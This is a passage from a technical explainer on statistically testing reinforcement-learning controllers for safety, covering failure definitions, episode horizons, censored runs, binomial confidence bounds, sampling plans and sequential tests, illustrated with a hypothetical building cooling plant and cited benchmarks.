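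That last rejection is a close call. The observed failure rate of 4.60% is below the threshold, and only the bound is above it. The bound is stricter than usual because the team tested nine noise settings per controller and divided the permitted 10% error among them (a Bonferroni correction). If this setting had been tested alone, the same 460 failures in 10,000 episodes would have given a bound of about 4.9%, and the car would have passed. The car did pass when small random noise was added to its actions, with failure rates of 4.44% and 4.35%. Its true failure rate is probably about the same in all three settings, and the different verdicts are more likely due to chance than to the noise making the car safer. For a controller this close to the threshold, the rate and the bound are much more informative than the verdict.

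### What happens with noisy sensors and actuators

When GS and colleagues added noise to both the sensors and the actions at 10% of each signal's range, the accepted point robot's failure rate rose from 2.87% to 68.15% of episodes. The car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 84.20% of episodes.

Nearly all of this comes from sensor noise. The point robot fails in 67.39% of episodes with sensor noise alone, and in only 2.96% with action noise alone. The ant is more sensitive to action noise. Its accepted controller fails in 36.00% of episodes with action noise alone, and in 92.00% with sensor noise alone. These figures suggest that a buyer should ask about the sensors, but they do not predict failures in operation, because the 10% noise level has not been matched to any real sensor.

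The ant trained with PPO shows why the combined definition matters. Without noise, it exceeds its safety budget in 97.51% of episodes. With sensor noise at 5% of the range, it does so in none, because it can no longer run well enough to break the speed limit. A test of safety alone would give it a perfect score, even though the share of episodes in which it fails its task rises from 15.55% to 85.70%.

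The combined measure can also miss a loss of performance. When the team delayed the car's actions by five time steps, the TRPO-Lagrangian controller's failure rate fell from 4.60% to 4.20% and the controller passed, but its average reward fell by a fifth, from 23.35 to 18.59. The slower car probably encounters fewer hazards, and it still meets the task's minimum standard, so the failure rate does not reflect the lost performance. The report should therefore include cost and performance alongside the failure rate.

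The test has three other limits. Each algorithm has only one training run, from seed 0, so the results cannot show that TRPO-Lagrangian is the better method. The evaluator chooses the safety budget. All the episodes are simulated, and GS and colleagues say the approach still needs a test in a real deployment.

### Setting the thresholds before the test

The choice of budget matters a great deal. GS and colleagues recalculated the results for the three TRPO-Lagrangian controllers with other budgets. The table gives the upper bound on the failure rate, averaged over nine settings with small, bounded noise:

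| Safety budget | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.5% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

On these averages, all three controllers would fail by a wide margin if the budget were halved, and all three would pass if it were raised to 250. Similarly, none passes if the acceptable failure rate is 2.5%, and all pass if it is 10%. The Lagrangian training used a limit of 25 on the average cost, and a controller with an average near 25 will exceed 25 in many individual episodes. These robots are not real machines, so no physical limit determines whether 50 or 100 is the right budget.

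A real plant usually has such limits. In a simulated paper mill, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, require the paper's weight per area to stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. Their definition of failure is less direct. They calculate

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

with recovery time as a share of the horizon, and count a failure if the score is below 0.8. If the other two terms were zero, the process could violate its limits 40% of the time and still not count as a failure. In practice the terms tend to rise together, and changing the weights by 20% moved the share of wrongly approved controllers, 4.4%, by only about 1.2 percentage points. Still, a plant manager would find it much easier to judge a limit in degrees or percent moisture than a score of 0.8.

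Jang and colleagues' better idea is a "deployment contract" that fixes the test distribution, the largest acceptable failure probability, the permitted error of the test and a fallback controller. The contract should also fix the weights and the 0.8 cut-off, which it does not list, because they determine what the failure probability refers to.

For the invented cooling plant, the engineers could set the limit by taking the temperature at which the building's equipment suffers damage and subtracting a margin for model error. They would write down how long the temperature may stay above the limit, if at all, and count any day on which the plant shuts down early as a failure. The test should check the limit against the true simulated temperature, not the noisy reading the controller receives. The engineers must set these rules before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they can adjust the limit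 until the controller passes, which is as misleading as picking the best of 50 networks on the test seeds.

The engineers should also save the highest temperature of every episode, to see how much the failure rate depends on the exact limit without rerunning the simulations. Suppose the limit is 27 °C, and three of the 100 episodes in the hottest case exceed it. If 14 episodes exceed 26.5 °C and one exceeds 27.5 °C, the failure rate could be 14% instead of 3% if the simulator's temperatures are half a degree too low, or 1% if they are half a degree too high.

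## How long should an episode run?

A failure rate per episode is meaningless without the horizon. In the hottest case, the invented cooling plant's controller fails in 3% of one-day episodes. If the engineers had simulated a month of hot weather at a time, the same controller could have failed in 60% of episodes. With one-hour episodes, the rate would have been about 0.13% on average.

### From one hot day to thirty

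If a controller fails in an episode with probability p, it gets through with probability 1 − p. It gets through n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one failure in n episodes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 30 hot days at 3% each, this is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The expected number of failed days is 0.9.

The simulated episodes are independent because each has its own seed, but real days may not be. Pump wear and the chillers' unknown capacity loss both carry over from one day to the next. If the most worn tenth of pumps cause all the failures and let the building overheat on 30% of hot days, the average failure rate is still 3% per day, but the chance of at least one failure in 30 days is only 10%.

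Dependence between days can also raise the risk. In a long heatwave, walls and floors may stay warm overnight, so the fifth day starts hotter than ordinary hot days in the site records. Even if the failure rate on each day is exactly 3%, the chance of at least one failure in 30 days can be anywhere from 3% to 90%, depending on how failures on different days are related. To estimate the risk over a heatwave, engineers should therefore simulate whole heatwaves.

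### When short runs can replace long ones

The hazard is the rate at which a system that has worked so far fails in the next moment. Suppose it has a constant value λ. Divide a period T into m short intervals, each with a failure probability of about λT/m. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/m)ᵐ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals shrink, so

chance of a failure by time T = 1 − exp(−λT)

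A constant hazard of 0.0305 per hot day gives the plant's failure probabilities of 3% for one day and 60% for 30 days. Requirements for critical systems usually specify failure rates per hour, which rely on the same constant-hazard model.

If the hazard is constant, an hour of operation is as informative at the start of a run as it is three weeks in. Three thousand one-day runs then provide as much evidence as 100 thirty-day runs that restart after every failure, and a cluster can finish the short runs sooner.

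The hazard of a real plant often changes with time:

| Process | At the invented plant | Problem with one-day episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up transient | the controller starts without a history of readings | 30 short runs contain 30 start-ups, a month-long run only one |
| Slow drift | a sensor reads slightly lower every day | the error returns to zero at midnight |
| Wear | a pump loses capacity over months | no run lasts long enough to wear out a pump |
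| Accumulating error | the controller misjudges the heat stored in the building | the misjudgement never has time to grow |
| Seasonal cycle | extreme heat occurs only in summer | a rate for hot days says little about a whole year |

With a changing hazard h(t), the chance of a failure by time T is

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

Suppose the plant's controller keeps a running estimate of the heat stored in the building, and the estimate drifts by 0.04 °C an hour. After 50 hours it is 2 °C off, and the controller starts the chillers too late. The hazard is zero for the first 50 hours and 0.1 per hour after that.

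10-hour episode: 1 − exp(0) = 0
100-hour episode: 1 − exp(−0.1 × 50) = 99.3%

The fault would not appear in a million 10-hour episodes, which total ten million hours, or in the plant's one-day episodes, but a single 100-hour episode would almost certainly reveal it.

Short episodes can cover a slow process if they start from the states it leads to. The plant's test covers wear by starting some episodes with an old pump. But the engineers have to know about the process, and a fault in the controller's memory appears only if the episode starts with that fault already present. A few very long runs are useful for finding slow processes that nobody anticipated.

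The test should also run longer than the episodes used in training. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated hopping robot trained to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. It generally learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. It would get an excellent score in a 300-step test. The team trained another hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, but with a method that treats the time limit as an interruption instead of the end of the task. This hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

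### Failures, time limits and censored runs

An episode can end because of the system's state or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for such simulations, calls the first "termination" and the second "truncation". Grid2Op, a power grid simulator, has both. According to *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), an episode ends if there is a blackout or some customers lose supply, or when it reaches the end of the data or a set number of steps.

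If an episode times out, a controller tested against a safety limit has not failed yet, and one tested on a goal has not succeeded yet. A tight deadline could therefore turn slow successes into failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which studies robot failures inside learned simulators, checked for this by extending 3,500 failed episodes that had reached the time limit to the maximum length set by the original simulator. Only 17 then succeeded, so the deadline had hardly affected the results.

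Where the deadline does matter, reporting results for several horizons is more informative than reporting them for one. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, reports success within 1,200 steps and within 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration. It also discloses that the team made 1,200 steps the main horizon for ordinary starts after seeing some of the results. Choosing the horizon that late is a weakness, but readers can compare the two figures.

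Average completion times need particular care because they can depend on the time limit. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of robots that navigate around obstacles, counts a run that misses the deadline as 3,600 seconds, the full time limit. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in 100 seconds in nine runs out of ten and gets stuck in the tenth. Its average time is 450 seconds under this rule, but would be 150 seconds if the limit were 600.

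Statisticians call a run right-censored if observation stops before the event of interest. They know only that the event would have come later, which *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) states formally. *X-CAL* (2021) explains that analysts generally cannot discard such cases, because the estimate would then be biased towards cases in which the event came early.

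A survival curve uses both complete and censored runs. It shows S(t), the probability that a system is still working after time t. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the curve by multiplying together, for each failure time, the share of running episodes that got past it:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all failure times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of failures at that time and nᵢ the number of runs still going just before it. Suppose the engineers start ten 30-day runs of the invented plant in hot weather, and two of them stop on day 10 because a computer needs maintenance:

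| Day | Runs still going | What happens | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | one fails | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | one fails | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | two stop early | 80% |
| 14 | 6 | one fails | 67% |
| 19 | 5 | one fails | 53% |
| 26 | 4 | one fails | 40% |
| 30 | 3 | planned end | 40% |

The estimated failure rate over 30 days is 60%. Counting the two interrupted runs as survivors would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 62.5%. The average time to failure among the five runs that failed is 14 days, which is the most misleading figure. The ten runs covered 180 days of operation, or 36 days per failure.

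The method assumes that interruptions are unrelated to approaching failures. A run stopped for computer maintenance meets that condition, but a run that ends because extreme temperatures crash the simulator does not. *FailPoint-X* counts runs stopped by its check for faulty physics as failures. Some starts triggered this check within the first few steps whichever model was running, so the team replayed all 437 valid starts with no model running. They found 51 of them unstable and prepared an additional set that leaves those 51 out.

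The ordinary mean survival time cannot be calculated when some runs never fail. Analysts can instead use the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen horizon. In the example, it is about 21 of the 30 days.

The same approach works for time to success. In *PhAIL*, robots move objects from one bin to another. An object lost outside the workspace gets an infinite completion time because the robot can never deliver it, while an attempt still in progress when time runs out is censored. The success rate at any deadline is then one point on a curve. If two controllers' curves cross, which controller is better depends on the deadline or on how one summarises the curve. ACT, one of the four models tested, ranked third by restricted mean time but first by its chance of beating a human's time.

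### The horizon inside the reward

Training software often applies a horizon of its own. It multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Pardo and colleagues note that this keeps the total finite when a task has no end. The weights add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This sum is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, but the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight, so later steps still count. At the cooling plant, 100 steps last a little over eight hours. Overheating 24 hours ahead has 5.5% of the weight of overheating now, and overheating 50 hours ahead has 0.24%. For the underwater vehicle described earlier, which acts 20 times a second, the same γ would give an effective horizon of five seconds.

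Training a controller on discounted reward does little to discourage slow failures. If the test also reports discounted reward, those failures will barely affect the score, so the test should count each failure in full, however late it occurs.

### Why 288 steps are not 288 observations

A one-day run of the cooling plant produces 288 temperatures, but the temperature at 2:05 p.m. is almost the same as at 2:00 p.m. Let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring steps, and suppose it falls to ρ² two steps apart, ρ³ three steps apart, and so on. For estimating an average, n steps then contain about as much information as

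n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0.95, the 288 steps count as about 7. An engineer who treats them as independent will calculate a standard error for the average temperature that is about six times too small. Recording the temperature every minute does not help. It gives 1,440 readings, but the correlation between neighbours rises to about 0.99, and the readings still count as about 7.

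Events within a run are related too. Thirty consecutive steps above the temperature limit all belong to one hot afternoon, so the day counts as one failure. Each *PhAIL* run contains several attempts to move an object, which share the same initial arrangement of objects. The benchmark therefore resamples whole runs to calculate confidence intervals. Resampling single attempts would make the intervals too narrow.

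Sometimes a single long run is still the natural choice, for instance to estimate average electricity use during prolonged heat. The early part reflects the starting state, so engineers discard it as a warm-up. They can choose its length by plotting the average of several runs over time and seeing where it levels off. They then divide the rest of the run into long blocks, average each block, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages, a method called batch means.

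For the invented plant, the engineers might simulate 65 days of steady summer weather, discard the first five, and divide the other 60 into 20 blocks of three days. Each block should consist of whole days, because otherwise some would contain more afternoons than others. The engineers also have to check that the averages of neighbouring blocks are nearly uncorrelated, and use longer blocks if they are not.

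Discarding the warm-up period is reasonable when estimating a long-run average, but it can hide failures. If the real plant restarts every Monday, failures during the restart belong in the failure rate.

### How long established benchmarks run

BOPTEST is a collection of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. Blum and colleagues describe tests that each last two weeks and are centred on a reference day. The building's built-in controller runs for a week before each test, so that the tested controller takes over a building in a realistic state. For a peak period, the reference day has the highest 15-minute heating or cooling load of the year. For a typical period, its highest load is close to the median of the daily maxima. Blum and colleagues keep these periods separate because controllers may differ more in some conditions than in others. IBPSA, the building-simulation association,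 lists five periods for one of the offices: peak heating, typical heating, peak cooling, typical cooling, and one that mixes heating and cooling.

Even a two-week episode can miss a weekly cycle if the simulated building's schedule has no weekends. In the IBPSA office, the built-in controller starts the pumps at 4 a.m. on Mondays instead of 6 a.m., to make up for the weekend. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) uses a different BOPTEST building whose schedule has no weekends, so a controller that handles Monday mornings badly could still do well there.

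In power grids, the consequences of a decision can take hours to appear. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that used Grid2Op. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, which can overload other lines and cause a blackout. Maintenance and simulated attacks disable lines for hours, and the controller has to wait before it can reconnect them. The organisers tested every controller on 24 week-long episodes, two from each month, to cover the seasons. Although each controller was tested over 48,384 steps, these came from only 24 separate episodes.

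Later work with Grid2Op uses longer episodes. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) sets controllers the task of keeping a grid running for a month and measures survival as the share of steps completed before a collapse. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (2024) reports average survival time in episodes of about 28 days. This average is a restricted mean, because no run can score more than the length of the episode.

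| Test | Length of an episode | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle (Chin and colleagues) | up to 52 seconds | 1,040 |
| Grid2Op contest | one week | 2,016 |
| BOPTEST | two weeks, after a one-week warm-up | 4,032 |
| *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* | about 28 days | 8,062 |
| *RL2Grid* | one month | about 8,600 |

The number of steps in an episode is hard to interpret without the length of each step. The underwater vehicle's 1,040 steps take less than a minute, while the same number would cover more than three and a half days at the cooling plant.

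### A claim that stops at 500 steps

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, state the limits of their claim unusually clearly. They tested three trained controllers on a task from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with safety costs. At each step, their program draws either one or four noisy versions of the controller's action and executes the first that passes a simple check. If none passes, it executes the controller's original action.

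A run succeeds if it incurs no safety cost before the robot first reaches a goal or completes 500 steps. An early stop or a numerical breakdown counts as a failure. The team fixed 256 seeds before the evaluation and ran each controller once per seed and setting. With one noisy version per step, the results were:

| Controller | No cost, goal reached | No cost, time ran out | Cost incurred | Lower bound on success |
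|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 133 | 45 | 69.4% |
| 2 | 60 | 127 | 69 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 107 | 98 | 51 | 67.0% |

The results with four versions were similar. Khilji and colleagues also calculated lower bounds on success if someone slightly shifted the centre of the noisy actions. These bounds range from 56.0% to 65.7%, and all six hold simultaneously with at least 99.9% confidence. The claim is that each controller avoids costs with a probability above 50%, which is a low standard. Between 18% and 27% of the runs incurred a cost.

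An earlier study counted a run as a success only if the robot reached the goal before incurring any cost, and it could not establish a success probability above 50%. Khilji and colleagues then used a 16-seed pilot to help choose the new definition of success, excluded the earlier results, and ran the final test on new seeds. The new seeds protect against a lucky sample, but the new definition is easier to meet, because a robot that stays safe for 500 steps without going anywhere counts as a success. Only 23% to 42% of the runs reached the goal without a cost.

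Khilji and colleagues state that their result does not show that the robot completes its task, tolerates sensor errors or stays safe after the run ends. The result applies to the average over those 256 starting states, not to starting states chosen in other ways. The budget for the permitted shift covers the whole run, and a constant shift of just under 0.001 per step uses it up in 500 steps.

Other Safety-Gymnasium tests run longer. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 steps for all ten tasks. Extending Khilji and colleagues' time limit to 1,000 steps could only lower the probability of success or leave it unchanged, because runs that timed out safely would have another 500 steps in which to incur a cost.

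## How many runs does a claim about the failure rate need?

Once the engineers of the hypothetical cooling plant have set the horizon and defined failure, each episode counts as either a failure or a success. The number of episodes they need depends mainly on how low a failure rate they want to claim and how many failures they observe.

### When nothing fails

Suppose the engineers want to claim that the controller fails on fewer than 1% of days. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. They want a controller with a rate of 1% to get through the test with a probability of at most β, the risk of error they accept:

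(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ β
N ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1% and β = 5%, the result is 298.1, so they need 299 episodes without a failure. The same formula gives the other entries:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs at 90% confidence | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

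Extra confidence is cheap. Going from 95% to 99% takes about half as many runs again, whereas a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. (For very small rates this becomes unaffordable, and engineers need other methods.)

At 95% confidence, N runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/N, because −ln(0.05) is almost 3 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. It advises using the rule for more than 30 cases. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more flexible formula. Solving the inequality above for p gives an upper bound of 1 − β^(1/N).

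By this rule, the skid-steer loader's 1,000 successful swing-ups in simulation rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but only under that test's loose definition of success.

The 5% means that if the engineers repeated the test many times on a controller that fails in exactly 1% of episodes, about one test in twenty would show no failures. It is easy to misread as the chance that the controller is bad, but a given controller has one true failure rate, which is either below 1% or not.

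### Three failures in 1,000 runs

The cooling plant's controller did fail, in 3 of 1,000 episodes. The zero-failure argument still works if the engineers replace "no failures" with "three failures or fewer". The number of failures in N independent episodes follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of k or fewer is

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(N, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail. This chance falls as p rises. For k = 3 and N = 1,000:

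| True failure rate | Chance of three failures or fewer |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 26% |
| 0.77% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% |

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing three or fewer failures equals β. At 95% confidence it is about 0.77%, more than twice the observed 0.3%. The result supports a claim of "less than 1%" but not "less than 0.5%", because a controller with a true rate of 0.5% would fail three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests. If none of the 1,000 episodes had failed, the bound would have been 0.3%.

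The bound is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which any spreadsheet can compute. GS and colleagues calculate theirs the same way. Here the bound applies to the failure rate averaged over the plant's ten equally weighted cases. It is much higher for the hottest case alone, which had all three failures.

### How many failures should a test allow?

Engineers can calculate a bound after running the test, as above, or they can choose beforehand a sampling plan that fixes the number of runs and the largest number of failures they will accept.

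Hanson and Beard show why allowing 5 failures in 2,000 runs is a poor plan for a limit of 0.25%, even though 5/2,000 is 0.25%. They plot the chance of passing against the true failure rate, a graph called an operating characteristic curve. A design that fails in 0.25% of runs passes this plan 62% of the time. The chance of passing is still 50% at a true rate of 0.28%, and it falls to 10% only at 0.463%.

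The largest probability of accepting a design that does not meet the requirement is the consumer's risk. Requirements at NASA typically limit it to 10%, which corresponds to 90% confidence. The producer's risk is the opposite one, that a good design fails the test. For a limit of 0.27% and a consumer's risk of 10%, Hanson and Beard's plans look like this:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Allowed share | Chance that a design with a true rate of 0.20% is rejected |
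|---|---|---|---|
| 852 | 0 | 0% | 82% |
| 1,970 | 2 | 0.10% | about 75% |
| 20,000 | 44 | 0.22% | about 25% |
| 200,000 | 509 | 0.25% | practically 0% |

All four plans protect the consumer equally well, but the small ones are much more likely to reject a producer's good design. Even a design that fails in 0.1% of runs, just over a third of the limit, has a 57% chance of at least one failure in 852 runs.

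Larger tests reject fewer good designs because chance affects the measured failure rate less. A design with a true failure rate of 0.20% averages four failures in 2,000 runs, give or take two, but the plan allows only two. In 20,000 runs it averages 40, give or take six, and the plan allows 44. In 200,000 runs it averages 400, give or take 20, far below the 509 allowed.

Engineers can also limit both risks from the start. Suppose they want at most a 10% chance of accepting a design with a failure rate of 0.25% and at most a 10% chance of rejecting one with a rate of 0.125%. The smallest plan that achieves this allows up to 13 failures in 7,579 runs. Hanson and Beard warn that without a limit on the producer's risk, projects tend to over-design the vehicle to pass. A heavier structure may cost far more than another night of computing, so they advise repeating some cases with many more runs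 to see how much of the design is due to the small sample.

The same arithmetic gives design values. With 90% confidence, at least 99.865% of flights stay below the highest load in 1,705 runs, or below the second highest in 2,880 runs. Taking the 99.865th percentile directly from 2,000 runs usually gives too low a figure. At the cooling plant, the engineers could be 95% confident that at least 99% of days stay below the highest of 299 daily peak temperatures. This works for any temperature distribution, and they do not need to choose a temperature limit first.

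### Normal, Wilson and exact intervals

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the normal approximation or Wald interval. With p̂ = k/N for the observed share, its upper bound is

p̂ + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided bound at 95% confidence. If nothing fails, p̂ is zero and so is the bound, so even ten successful runs would "prove" that the controller never fails.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the formula's coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true rate, can be poor even with a large sample. For a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs and then drops to 79.2% at 592. This drop occurs because, if exactly one run fails, the interval's upper end is just above 0.5% with 591 runs and just below it with 592. The probability of exactly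 one failure is about 15%. Coverage can fall to 87.5% even when at least five failures and five successes are expected, which is the condition under which textbooks often call the formula safe.

Wilson's method, which an earlier table used for the underwater vehicle, takes the standard error from the candidate failure rate instead of the observed share. Its upper bound is

(k + z²/2 + z · √(k(N − k)/N + z²/4)) / (N + z²)

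With no failures this is about 2.7/N, slightly below the correct 3/N. Two other methods guarantee their coverage. One is the exact bound, and the other is the Okamoto bound, which adds the same margin to the observed share however many runs fail. For 1,000 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are:

| Method | No failures | Three failures | Guaranteed coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.58% | no |
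| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.75% | no |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.30% | 0.77% | yes |
| Okamoto | 3.9% | 4.2% | yes |

A controller with a true failure rate of 0.59% has three failures or fewer in about 16% of tests. In those tests, the normal approximation would put the upper bound below the true rate, so it would make this error over three times as often as it should.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use Wilson or exact intervals because some want coverage close to 95% on average, while others want a guarantee that it never falls below 95%. Brown and colleagues want the former and recommend Wilson's interval, among others. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't need the guarantee, because its coverage is often well above 95%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) also criticises this conservatism, but says the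 exact method is the one to choose among equal-tailed intervals if coverage must never fall below the stated level.

The exact bound suits an acceptance test better than Wilson's interval, which is accurate on average over all possible failure rates but may be too optimistic near the rate that matters to the buyer. The exact bound is also only slightly more conservative here, at 0.02 percentage points above Wilson's for three failures. Wilson's interval is reasonable for a chart that compares many success rates around 50%.

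### What the software does by default

Engineers who rely on their software's default method may not get a valid bound. Statistical model checkers simulate a model with random behaviour many times and report a probability with a confidence interval. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) surveyed the default methods of 11 such tools. They call a method sound if its coverage never falls below the stated confidence, whatever the true probability.

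Eight of the tools let the user fix the number of runs. Five of these use a sound method for probabilities, but three of the five use the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. It always requires 18,445 runs to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The exact method needs at most 9,701 runs, when the probability is near 50%, and far fewer when it is near 0 or 1, where most failure rates lie.

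Ten of the tools let the user set the desired precision and then stop automatically. Only the two that use the Okamoto bound are sound. Six others recalculate an ordinary confidence interval as the runs come in and stop once it is narrow enough. One of these six uses the exact interval, which is sound for a fixed number of runs but loses its guarantee when it is used to decide when to stop. The remaining two tools use a method that seems to work in practice but has no complete proof.

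As a result, Budde and colleagues changed the defaults of their tool, modes. It now calculates the number of runs in advance from the worst case of the exact method, then carries out all of them.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Each repeated check gives the controller another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the cooling plant's engineers want to show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. They plan 299 runs, but one fails. With one failure they need 473 runs, so they continue. A second failure would take them to 628 runs, a third to 773 and, finally, a fourth to 913.

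Each of these plans on its own has a consumer's risk of 5%. But a controller that fails in exactly 1% of episodes now has five chances to pass, and it passes at one of them almost 12% of the time. Checking the bound after every run gives the same 12%, because those five points are the earliest at which each number of failures is low enough to pass.

If a test continues indefinitely, an ordinary high-confidence interval recalculated after every run is certain, for some true rates, to exclude the true rate at some point. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, and their result also applies to the exact interval. They found that most earlier work on their problem used intervals this way, which invalidated the published proofs.

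Budde and colleagues tested stopping simulations once a normal-approximation confidence interval is narrow enough. They used 44 benchmark problems and estimated averages rather than failure rates. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but coverage was significantly lower in 16 problems and only 72.3% in the worst.

Researchers who test robots also face the temptation to add trials after an inconclusive result. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) call this p-hacking, even when it is inadvertent. Their test lets the evaluator stop early, up to a maximum number of trials set beforehand.

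### Tests that allow for repeated looks

The simplest fix is to divide the permitted error among the planned looks. With five looks, the engineers could use a 99% bound at each, and the total risk of error would be at most 5%. The first look would then require 459 runs without a failure instead of 299.

The shares need not be equal, and there can be infinitely many looks as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the looks are evenly spaced and each gets a fixed fraction of the previous look's share, such as half, the interval's width never approaches zero, however many runs the engineers add. The width does approach zero if the shares fall more slowly, and in the long run it shrinks faster if the looks are spaced further and further apart.

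A sequential test avoids the waste by using the fact that each look includes all the earlier runs. The classic one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. A one-sided version for the cooling plant compares how well the results fit a failure rate of 0.1% and a rate of 1%. After N runs with k failures, the ratio is

L = (0.001/0.01)ᵏ · (0.999/0.99)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Every successful run multiplies L by about 1.009, and every failure divides it by 10. The engineers accept the controller as soon as L reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk.

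To see why they may look after every run, suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The average factor by which the next run changes L is then

0.01 · 0.1 + 0.99 · (0.999/0.99) = 0.001 + 0.999 = 1

L starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is above 1%, L tends to fall and the chance is even lower.

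Without a failure, the controller passes after 332 runs, compared with 299 in the fixed plan. With one failure it needs 587 runs instead of 473, and with two it needs 842 instead of 628. In return, the engineers can check the results at any time and continue for as long as they like.

A controller with a true failure rate of 0.6% meets the requirement but may never pass, because L tends to fall for any rate above about 0.4%. The engineers can set a maximum number of runs and fail any controller that has not passed by then. This increases the producer's risk but not the consumer's. They must also choose the 0.1% before the test, since choosing it afterwards would let them fit it to the results.

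A confidence sequence extends this idea from a single decision to an interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals that, with a probability of at least 95%, all contain the true value:

P(the interval after t runs contains p, for every t) ≥ 95%

For an ordinary interval, this guarantee holds only at one value of t fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, engineers can stop by any rule, including "when it looks good". One way to build the sequence is to calculate a ratio like L for every possible failure rate q, using predictions from the earlier runs in the numerator and q in the denominator. The interval contains every rate whose ratio has not reached 20.

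The flexibility makes the intervals wider, though Howard and colleagues kept theirs to less than twice the usual width over a very large range of sample sizes. For small failure rates, it can also require many more runs. A version that starts by treating all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely would need 984 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%, compared with 332 for the test designed for that limit. *Beyond Binary Success* similarly reports that a general-purpose confidence sequence needed more trials to compare robot controllers than tests designed for comparison did.

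Confidence sequences can still save many runs when the alternative is a crude correction. The tool by Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Part of that saving comes from other improvements, and the tool addresses a harder problem than testing one finished controller. Robotics researchers are adopting similar methods. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses them to rank several controllers at once and to decide after each trial which one to run next.

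### What every bound assumes

All these bounds assume that the episodes are independent draws from the stated test distribution. GS and colleagues say that in a simulator this requires a new random starting state for every episode, new noise, and a full reset so that nothing carries over. If the engineers run a deterministic controller 20 times on each of 50 seeds, they have 50 independent results, not 1,000. If they hold the chillers' capacity loss fixed throughout, the bound applies only to that value.

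In the cooling plant's test, the engineers ran exactly 100 episodes of each case instead of drawing a case at random for each episode. The total number of failures therefore varies slightly less than the binomial formula assumes, so the bound of 0.77% is a little cautious.

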